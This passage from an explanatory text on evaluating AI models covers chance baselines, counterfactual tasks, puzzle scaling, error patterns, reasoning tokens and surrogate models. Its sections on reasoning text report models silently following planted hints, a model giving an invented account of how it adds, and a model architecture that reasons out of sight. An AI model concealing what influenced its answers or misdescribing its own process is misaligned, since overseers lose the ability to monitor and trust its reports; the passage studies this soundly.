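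A result like this is easy to misread if the chance level is left out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks after the images had gone. By the same measure, the models on VMMU kept 71%, but random guessing would have "kept" 36%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a lower figure:

$$\frac{51.47 - 25.92}{72.74 - 25.92} \approx 55\%$$

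Pooling several models makes the problem worse. One published rule counts a question as answerable without its image if any of the tested models gets it right. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) applied this rule to five models. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, but would have flagged 69.9% if all five models had guessed at random.

Asadi's group found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when testers removed the image without saying so. Telling the model that the image is missing can therefore lead testers to underestimate how much it can infer from the text alone.

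The group also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing an X-ray, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. That proves the questions contain strong cues, but not that the leading models used them. In general, if a system keeps its score without the image, a shortcut is available, but the system might still use the image when it has one. To find out whether it does, the tester can substitute an image that makes a different answer correct, as Patterson did with false coordinates in the GeoGuessr match.

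Models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave twelve reasoning models only the answer options. Some successes were shallow, such as picking the one item that did not belong in a kitchen, but in others the model recalled relevant facts or worked out what the missing question probably was. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), based on 27 models and 15 benchmarks, suggests having models reason before they see the options. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how models perform in practice when the models reasoned in that order.

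### Altering a rule

The base-9 sums used earlier to compare recall with rule-use are a counterfactual task, an altered version of ordinary addition. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term and argued that a general procedure should work about equally well on both versions of a task, while one fitted to the usual conditions should do worse on the altered version. GPT-4 and three other models mostly beat chance on the altered tasks but did worse on them than on the normal ones, so the paper concluded that their skills were at least partly tied to familiar conditions.

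The longest argument over such tasks concerns letter-string analogies, in which the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way:

a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. For the counterfactual version, the tester supplies a shuffled alphabet. One that begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends with p d i c s e gives this problem:

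b f z t → b f z n
p d i c → ?

In this alphabet, n comes after t and s comes after c, so the answer is p d i s. A system that reverts to the ordinary alphabet would write p d i d.

### The letter-string dispute

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 students on problems using the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most problem types, and the psychologists concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West then tested GPT-3 on the shuffled alphabet described above and found that it did much worse than people.

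Lewis and Mitchell reported similar failures in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (February 2024). Their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), used 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols. The contrast was smaller on the hardest problems, because people (26.0%) and GPT-4 (19.5%) both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet.

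In April 2024, Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which language models were known to do badly. They gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code, which it mostly used to look up positions. With the tool, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with adjacent letters and 30 of 60 with steps of two, where the answer skips a letter. This was about the same as the roughly 100 people who tried each type. Without the tool, it did significantly worse than people.

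The group also checked for contamination, since the shuffled alphabet was already public. GPT-4 with code did equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet. Without code, an older version of GPT-4 whose training data ended before the problems appeared did about as badly as the newer version.

But the control changed more than whether GPT-4 could run code. Without code, it had to give only its answer, at temperature 0. With code, it could reason in writing first, ran at temperature 1 and got another attempt whenever it declined to answer. Written reasoning alone might have raised the score. Separating their effects would take the four-cell design described for ARC-AGI-3, with code and written reasoning each turned on or off. The counting explanation does have some support, because GPT-4 got nine of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two, and in those cases it had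 not used code to measure the step.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that one can see that n follows t in an altered alphabet without knowing that t is the ninth letter. In their comprehension check, which asked directly for the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet, GPT-4 answered correctly at least 97% of the time, even for letters that had moved. Difficulty with counting is therefore a weak explanation for failures with adjacent letters, though it could still matter for larger steps.

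The results of their experiment with digit matrices, which involved no alphabet, are harder to explain by counting. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of digits with a pattern and fills in a blank, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. In a separate check, GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine positions.

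The two sides' main results are compatible. Lewis and Mitchell have good evidence that the GPT models they tested were less robust than people when the models answered directly. Webb's group showed that GPT-4, when it could use code and reason before answering, could find a rule in an unfamiliar alphabet and apply it, which it could not have done from memorised alphabetical sequences alone.

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) reran the test with newer models and 600 problems of each type.

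| Solver | Adjacent letters | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |
| GPT-4 with code (2024) | 67% | 50% |
| People (2024) | not given | 51.5% |

Long's group mentions no code tool, so GPT-5.4 probably tracked the letters in its reasoning tokens. Even at low effort, it scored 89.33% on adjacent letters, so the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 don't predict how the best current models will perform. However, every problem used the same shuffled alphabet, which had been online since 2023. Repeating the test with a newly shuffled alphabet would show whether contamination had helped.

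The low scores need care too. In some problems the solver has to repair a sequence, and here the weaker models did very badly with steps of two: Qwen scored 3%, GLM 7% and Kimi 48%. A problem of this type in the ordinary alphabet might read:

m q r s t → p q r s t
h i w k l → ?

The expected answer is h i j k l, which repairs the sequence. But "replace the first letter with p" also fits the example, and gives p i w k l. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer and did not classify the errors. In Webb and colleagues' test, GPT-4 failed all ten repair problems with steps of two, and every error followed a valid alternative rule. Some of the newer models' errors may be of this kind, so 3% may understate their ability to find rules.

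### Correct answers from unintended rules

The opposite mistake is to credit a system with the intended rule because its answer is correct. In the ConceptARC study, models stated a rule with each answer. Beger and colleagues judged that 20.9% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that fitted all the examples but missed the intended idea, and 6.3% came with a rule that did not fit the examples. These judgements are fairly reliable. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, each pair agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

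Representing colours as digits created cues that the designers did not intend. In a puzzle about objects above and below each other, o3 based its rule on the fact that one colour had a larger digit than the other in both examples.

In another puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A covered shape has fewer visible cells, so this shortcut worked on the examples and would have worked on every test grid for that puzzle. Accuracy on those grids could not have revealed the shortcut, but a new grid with a sparse shape on top of a solid one could.

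Some puzzles are also easy to get right by luck. In one, the only plausible answers were either a line across the top or a line down the right side, so a solver with the wrong rule would be right about half the time. With ten test grids, that solver would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea with a program that generates puzzles of the same kind, producing 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Solving all ten grids is better evidence that a model has found a general rule, but a model can know the rule and still fail. If it drew 95% of grids correctly, it would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

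Beger's group also tested whether GPT-5.2 depended on the digits themselves by replacing each digit with a symbol such as "@" or "#". Its accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The group tentatively concluded that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits, so its normal score overstates how well it handles unfamiliar puzzles. Symbols may also be harder to process, for instance because the model splits them into tokens differently. Testing several sets of symbols, and asking the model to copy a grid of them without solving a puzzle, would help distinguish these explanations.

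### Making the puzzle bigger

A tester can also keep the rules and enlarge the problem. A general procedure should still work when the problem becomes too large for memorised solutions to cover. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) did this with several puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $N$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

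*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up on these two puzzles, summarises Apple's findings. Reasoning models handled the first moves of Hanoi, but their performance fell sharply beyond about eight disks. On puzzles too big for them, they wrote fewer tokens, apparently stopping early. Apple took these results as signs that the models' reasoning breaks down.

Critics replied that requiring the models to write out every move had caused some of the failures. At ten tokens per move, the solution to a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 330,000 tokens, more than many models could produce in one answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 for a short program that prints the fifteen-disk solution. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. These tests were preliminary, and the program appears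 in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered it.

Some River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people. A grader that marks those items wrong penalises the model for the tester's mistake. Apple's researchers then limited their analysis to smaller puzzles and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, so neither output limits nor impossible items can explain the failure.

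Output limits don't fully explain the trouble at eight disks either, since 255 moves would take only about 2,550 tokens. Accumulated slips might. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is

$$p^{\,2^N-1}$$

With $p = 0.999$, the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. The score would fall sharply even though the model was just as reliable on every move. A tester can check for this by showing the model positions from the middle of a solution and asking only for the next move. If accuracy per move is the same with six disks as with twelve, the lower score comes from accumulated errors. If accuracy per move is lower with twelve, the model is failing to follow the procedure as the puzzle grows.

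Apple's researchers also gave models the algorithm, but this did not meaningfully improve performance on Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, a puzzle with fewer moves. Like the critics' result with the short program, this suggests that finding the method was not the main obstacle in Hanoi. Researchers still disagree about whether failing to carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake is a failure of reasoning. Someone explaining a score can avoid that question by describing the failure more exactly, for example as "could not list all the moves for ten disks".

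The points at which early 2025 models failed are also a poor guide to where current models fail. The letter-string results show how much model performance can change in two years. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness, which shows that a harness can make a capable model fail at long tasks. A new test of the Apple puzzles should therefore keep the model's reasoning between turns, and it should also check that every puzzle has a solution.

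### Designing a fair altered task

The two versions of a task should be equally long and use the same wording. Lewis and Mitchell printed an alphabet in the prompt even when it was the ordinary one, so that the altered version would not have an extra line. They also tried three prompts and kept the one that worked best for the models. Incidental features such as the order of the options need balancing too. In a task about matching stories, GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 times when it came second, while the order made no difference for people.

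The arithmetic should also be equally hard in both bases. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100 and requires two carries, but the same sum in base 10 requires none, so a lower score in base 9 might reflect trouble with carrying. A fairer comparison is 38 + 62 in base 10, which also comes to 100 and takes two carries.

A comprehension check shows whether the system understood the altered rule and lets the tester estimate how far the score should drop. Suppose a letter-string problem requires two look-ups in the shuffled alphabet, one to find the rule and one to apply it. In Lewis and Mitchell's check, GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly only 75% of the time when letters had moved. If look-up errors are independent, both look-ups would succeed about 56% of the time, so a score of 90% in the ordinary alphabet would fall to about 51% with no loss of skill at analogies. For GPT-4, which scored 97%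 on the same check, the expected score would be about 85%. Scores much lower than these estimates would need another explanation.

Testers should also use several alterations, because a single shuffled alphabet may be unusually hard or may have leaked. Before running the test, they should look for items with more than one reasonable answer and either remove them or decide to accept any answer that follows a valid rule.

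People should take the same altered task as the models. If people's scores hold and the model's fall, the altered task was probably not much harder. When Lewis and Mitchell combined symbol alphabets with one further complication, such as a longer string, people's accuracy also dropped substantially, so a model's low score on those problems is much weaker evidence that it lacks a general rule. Long's group took its human score from an earlier study, so its comparison is not fully matched.

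## Using errors, reasoning effort and reasoning text as evidence

Two systems with the same score can make quite different mistakes, and the pattern of mistakes is often better evidence of how a system reached its answers than the score is. A closed model's interface also usually returns a count of reasoning tokens and some text about how the model reached its answer. Of these three kinds of evidence, the text is the easiest to overrate.

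### Where mistakes should fall

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and moving each letter back three places recovers the word. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on such ciphers and argued that the models still show the effects of their original training task, predicting the next word. GPT-4 made some mistakes that a program shifting each letter back would not make. Some of its wrong decodings were well-known sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do." Others were about ciphers and decryption when the hidden message was not, apparently because the instructions had used those words.

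Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the cipher to compare four possible processes.

| Process | Where errors should fall |
|---|---|
| Exact rule-following | Nowhere |
| Rule-following with random slips | At shifts that take more steps |
| Memorisation | At shifts that are rare online |
| Preference for likely text | On answers that are unlikely strings of letters |

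A solver can undo a shift of 25 by moving each letter one place forward, so a shift of $k$ needs only $\min(k, 26-k)$ steps. A shift of 13 needs the most steps, but it is also by far the most common shift online, because forums use it to hide spoilers. Accuracy should therefore be lowest at 13 if errors come from slips in these steps, and highest there if the model relies on memorisation.

Prabhakar and colleagues encoded seven-letter strings, ranging from "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", with a shift cipher at all 25 shifts and asked GPT-4 to decode them one letter at a time. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, jumped at 13 and recovered towards 25. GPT-4 decoded 53% of the most likely strings and 8% of the least likely at shift 4, compared with 70% and 26% at shift 13. The errors fit a mixture of slips, memorisation and a preference for likely text, and they rule out exact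 rule-following.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so its failures with letters do not show that it couldn't do the underlying arithmetic.

### Fitting the errors

When several influences act at once, a logistic regression can estimate each one separately. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, which are 0 at 50% accuracy and about 2.2 at 90%:

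$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{steps required} + b_2 \times \log P(\text{answer text})$$

The constant $b_0$ sets the overall level, and the coefficient $b_1$ is the change in log-odds for each extra step. If $b_1$ is −0.3, each step multiplies the odds of success by 0.74, and a system that gets 90% right on three-step problems should get about 38% right on twelve-step ones. If the errors are slips, $b_1$ should be clearly negative. A value near zero would fit memorised answers or a hidden tool, since neither becomes less accurate as calculations get longer.

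A positive $b_2$ means that the system does better when the answer is likely text, even with the same number of steps. If the system calculated exactly, $b_2$ would be zero. GPT-4's odds of success were about 13 times as high for the most likely strings as for the least likely at shift 4, and about 7 times as high at shift 13. Each group had 100 strings, so chance could explain the difference between those two factors.

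The probabilities of the answers must come from another model, even where an interface returns the tested model's log-probabilities. The tested model's probability for an answer, given the question, is its confidence in that answer. Using it would be circular, because confidence would tend to predict success whatever process produced the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues used GPT-2, a much older open-weight model, and measured the probability it assigned to each string after the words "The word is", without the cipher in the prompt. If the tested model would assign different probabilities in that context, the estimate of $b_2$ will usually shrink towards zero, so a small $b_2$ is weaker evidence than a large one.

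Their full regression also included how often each shift appears in a large sample of web text, as a measure of memorisation. The number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer all had highly significant effects. These effects were easier to separate because the same strings appeared at every shift, so unlikely strings were no more common at the hard shifts.

A regression describes where errors fall, but more than one process can produce the same coefficients. A positive $b_2$ could arise when the model decodes each letter or when it puts the letters together. GPT-4's written steps helped distinguish these possibilities. Its final answer sometimes differed from the letters it had just decoded, as if a person worked out S, T, A, Z and then wrote "stay". For the most likely strings at shift 13, 55 of its 70 correct answers followed steps that spelled something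 else. For the least likely strings, the same mismatch produced errors. At shift 4, GPT-4 decoded 21 of them correctly, letter by letter, but then gave a wrong final answer for 14 of those 21.

### The same errors in a reasoning model

GPT-4 did not get the training in long reasoning that newer models get. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word.

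Because o1 scored close to 100% on many of those tasks, there were too few errors to analyse. McCoy and colleagues dealt with this partly by making the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Easier lists had not shown this difference.

McCoy and colleagues also counted reasoning tokens, which OpenAI reported even though it hid the text. When forming acronyms, o1 was 100% accurate with first letters and 99.9% accurate with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. So token counts can show that a task is harder for a model when accuracy does not, but not why it is harder. They suggested that o1 might favour likely text as it writes, or when it chooses between possible lines of reasoning, but they could not tell which without seeing the reasoning text.

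GPT-4 and o1 are old models, so their accuracy on these ciphers doesn't indicate how accurate current models would be. The method still works with a closed model if the tester makes the items hard enough to produce errors.

### What extra reasoning tokens do

If a model's score rises when it writes more reasoning tokens, the extra computation is helping. The rise does not show what the computation does. The model may be carrying out more steps of a procedure, or it may be guessing repeatedly and checking each guess. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the model always recognises a right answer, four attempts succeed with probability

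$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

The score more than doubles although no single attempt has become any better.

Extra tokens may help even when their content is irrelevant. Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to go through the same decoding steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter. It did about as badly as with no reasoning, so it needed the letters themselves. GPT-6 Astra behaves differently. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a September 2026 test in which Astra answered competition maths questions immediately, without written reasoning (also called chain of thought, or CoT). Astra got 77.1% right. When the researchers added a list of the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, its accuracy rose by 12.4 points.

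A transformer performs some computation at every token it reads, so a longer prompt allows more computation even if the added text is meaningless filler. Part of a gain in maths scores that seems to come from careful written reasoning could therefore come from the extra computation. A tester can estimate how large that part is by comparing the model's accuracy with its own reasoning and with filler of the same length. Filler did not help on every test, and on one test of strategic reasoning, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

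### Answering without visible reasoning

The opposite approach is to stop the model from reasoning and see how much of the score remains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning. The researchers who tested the filler therefore told Astra to give its answer as the first token, and checked that the interface reported no reasoning tokens. They ran 37 benchmarks and compared the results with earlier GPT-5.5 results.

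| Benchmark, without visible reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 had a different prompt from Astra and answered each question eight times instead of once. These differences could account for a few points, but hardly for a rise from 1% to 55%.

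Such results are often summarised as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra's horizon for maths without visible reasoning at 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 37-benchmark study's estimate was 15 to 40 minutes. Astra clearly improves on earlier models, but its horizon in minutes is uncertain because the study's estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the main set of 31 gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate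 was 9 minutes.

If a model gets the same score without reasoning tokens, its reasoning text cannot explain that score. But the model may still do a lot of computation without producing reasoning tokens. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, in which a block of layers passes its output back through itself several times without turning the intermediate results into text. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more details of the architecture.

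Astra's improvement could come from looping, better training, or familiarity with public test items such as the ARC puzzles. Scores without visible reasoning can't separate looping from better training, because either would let the model do more without writing anything down. Testing the model on new items could at least help check for familiarity.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and later explanations

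A model uses its raw reasoning tokens as input when it produces an answer, but a company's summary of those tokens has no effect on the answer. If a step is missing from the summary, an outsider can't tell whether the model skipped it or the summary left it out. An explanation that the tester requests afterwards is even further removed from the process that produced the answer, because it responds to a new question and the model can make it up from the conversation so far.

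Even raw reasoning may contribute little to the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the answers of 16 frontier models depended on individual steps in their written reasoning. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the study calls the rest "decorative". In DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 91–93% were necessary on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But a step can be unnecessary because the question was easy or because another step repeats it, so a low percentage of necessary steps does not show that the written reasoning is false.

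Reasoning text is more reliable evidence when it predicts what the model does next. ARC Prize's May diagnosis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is strongest where a model's later moves matched the theory in its reasoning text.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers can plant a known influence on a model's answer and check whether its reasoning text mentions it. In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an opinion about the answer or a line of metadata that contained it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the team checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that reasoning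 text discloses what influenced the answer.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the 2025 figures do not apply to reasoning models in general. The rate also depends on the marking method. In related work, Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean very little.

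A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. This gap matters more to outsiders, since anyone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements, whatever the cause. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the information, but final answers are also shorter and may just leave out much of the reasoning.

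These rates determine how much a model's silence is worth. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a cue influenced an answer, and that the model never credits a cue that had no influence. If it acknowledges influential cues 25% of the time, its silence lowers the probability of influence only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 43\%$$

If a model mentions the hints it uses 89.9% of the time, reasoning text that doesn't mention a hint would lower the probability that the model used one from 50% to 9%. A tester can estimate this rate for a closed model by planting hints and reading whatever text the interface returns. The estimate applies to a real benchmark only if the model treats the benchmark's natural cues much as it treats planted ones.

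In a similar comparison from OpenAI's tests of Astra, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning text looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so private reasoning text is not always more revealing than the final answer. Across OpenAI's tests, Astra also wrote less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote almost none.

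### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

The hint experiments test whether a model mentions an influence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it works out sums such as 36 + 59 with its internal process. The researchers traced that process using the closed model's weights, which they had access to because they worked at Anthropic.

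The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the total as somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out the last digit, 5, from the sum of 6 and 9. Together the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had solved the problem, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

An outsider with only the answer and the explanation would probably have concluded that Claude carried the 1. The errors might have raised some doubt. Forgetting to carry gives 85, which is ten too low, and can happen only in sums that involve carrying. A poor estimate combined with a correct last digit could give 85 or 105, and similar errors could occur in any sum. But a model that gets nearly all two-digit sums right makes few errors, and a mixture of forgotten and unnecessary carries could produce the same pattern as poor estimates.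 Lindsey's group inferred the two paths from internal evidence, by analysing a more readable approximation of the network and then altering parts of the real one to check the result.

Claude may have given a false explanation without meaning to. Its training data must contain many explanations of carrying, and a model can learn to explain addition from those without learning anything about how it adds. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained two small open-weight models to perform tasks without writing any reasoning. In one task, the model had to look up two numbers in a table, subtract the smaller from the larger and use the result to find a colour in a second table. The instructions didn't mention the subtraction, so the models had to learn that step from examples. When asked afterwards to explain themselves, the models mostly invented wrong reasons.

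In a variant of that task that used addition, the model often stated the right rule, but it had guessed the same rule about as often before any training. Comparing explanations from before and after training is a useful control in general, because an explanation the model would give without having learned the task is no evidence of how it performs the task. The models in this experiment were small, and the narrow training had damaged their general ability to explain things, so larger models may do better.

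Ferrara's *OWMI* (2026), short for open-weight masked introspection, tested a simpler kind of self-report. Ferrara altered part of a model's internal activity in some trials, left it unchanged in others as a control, and asked the model whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the answers of eight open-weight models scored 0.5007. A simple classifier that read the activity of two of the models detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the information was present inside those networks. A model that had practised making such reports scored almost 1, which shows that the task was possible. Noticing an artificial alteration also differs from describing an ordinary strategy, but the result still gives little reason to treat a model's account of its own workings as an observation of them.

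### Astra's symbolic notes

The most prominent current claim about how a closed model represents a problem is ARC Prize's, that GPT-6 Astra turns unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". Under the standard harness, Astra wrote the notes it carried forward in its own shorthand. One line, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", matches operations in the game to the positions of the controls that perform them. Another recorded the turn number, where the player was, what it was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

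Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes his response of 3 September 2026, in which he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates such models. He said his judgement was very tentative until more is known about the system, and that the key open question is how robust the ability is.

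The notes are good evidence that Astra can describe a game in symbols, but they don't establish whether it relies on those descriptions to choose moves or what format its internal representations take. A chess player, for example, can write down a game in standard notation without thinking in notation.

Astra did much better when the Provider Adapter preserved its hidden reasoning, so its visible notes were probably missing something useful. Compaction may account for part of the gap. ARC Prize cannot see what the preserved reasoning contains, so the highest scores are not evidence that this reasoning is symbolic.

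Outsiders could corrupt Astra's notes to test whether it uses them. The harness is public, so a tester can save a game partway through, edit the notes and let Astra continue from the same position. The quoted line suits this test well because the board shows where the controls are but not what each one does. The tester would swap the positions listed for "9−" and "14+" and compare Astra's next moves under several conditions.

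| Notes that Astra receives | If it relies on the notes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Clicks the right control | Clicks the right control |
| Two controls swapped | Clicks the wrong control of the pair | Clicks the right control |
| Same facts in plain English | Clicks the right control, unless the shorthand itself helps | Clicks the right control |
| Deleted | Has to explore again | Carries on as before |

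The swap is the most informative condition because it predicts a particular wrong click, as the false coordinates did in the GeoGuessr match. A lower score alone could mean that the odd notes had confused the model. Astra should see only the current board and the notes, because earlier moves, or hidden reasoning preserved from them, would let it recover the right positions. The tester should also repeat the swap in many games and look at the first relevant click in each, since one wrong click may lead Astra to notice the error and correct its notes.

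If Astra consistently clicked the wrong control, that would be strong evidence that it uses its notes to plan, and would support Marcus's claim that the system manipulates symbolic descriptions as well as writing them. The plain-English condition would show whether the compact notation matters or only the facts in it. Neither result would show how the network represents the notes internally. The network converts every note into long lists of numbers before using it. Those numbers might keep the controls and their effects as separate parts that the network can recombine, or blend them into a general impression of the game, and both kinds of network could make the same wrong click.

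## Using open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers need a network's weights to find out how it represents Astra's notes, or anything else. Those who don't have the weights often study a surrogate, an open-weight model that stands in for the closed one. They show that the two models behave alike on a task, find the mechanism behind the surrogate's behaviour, and conclude that the closed model probably uses the same mechanism.

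Similar scores are not enough to show that an open-weight model can stand in for a closed one, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar pairs of models are in their answers, in which parts of the input influence those answers and, for open models, in their internal activity.

### A readout that works through an API

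To compare an open model with a closed one, researchers need a number that both can supply. For true-or-false questions, Chlenski and colleagues used the log-odds, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Each log-probability is the answer's logit minus a term that depends on the whole vocabulary. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = \Big(z_{\text{true}} - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - \Big(z_{\text{false}} - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) = z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{false}}$$

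The log-probability of a single answer would be less useful. If a model became more likely to start its reply with "Well", the log-probabilities of both answers would fall, even if the difference between them stayed the same.

The log-odds also say something about the inside of the network. A transformer calculates each logit by multiplying its final internal vector $h$, a list of thousands of numbers, with a fixed vector $u$ for that token. It follows that

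$$\ell = h \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = h \cdot v$$

An outsider who sees two log-probabilities can therefore measure the network's internal state along one direction, $v$, without seeing the rest of it.

### Removing one sentence at a time

BoolQ is a set of true-or-false questions, each with a passage that contains the evidence. To find out which sentences matter to a model, Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence from the prompt, measured the log-odds again and put the sentence back before removing the next. The attribution of sentence $i$ is the change that its removal causes:

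$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(\text{full prompt}) - \ell(\text{prompt without sentence } i)$$

A sentence with a positive attribution pushed the model towards "true", and one with a negative attribution pushed it towards "false". Here is an invented example for the question "Does the Danube flow through more than one capital city?"

| Prompt | Log-odds, model A | Attribution | Log-odds, model B | Attribution |
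|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 4.0 | | 3.8 | |
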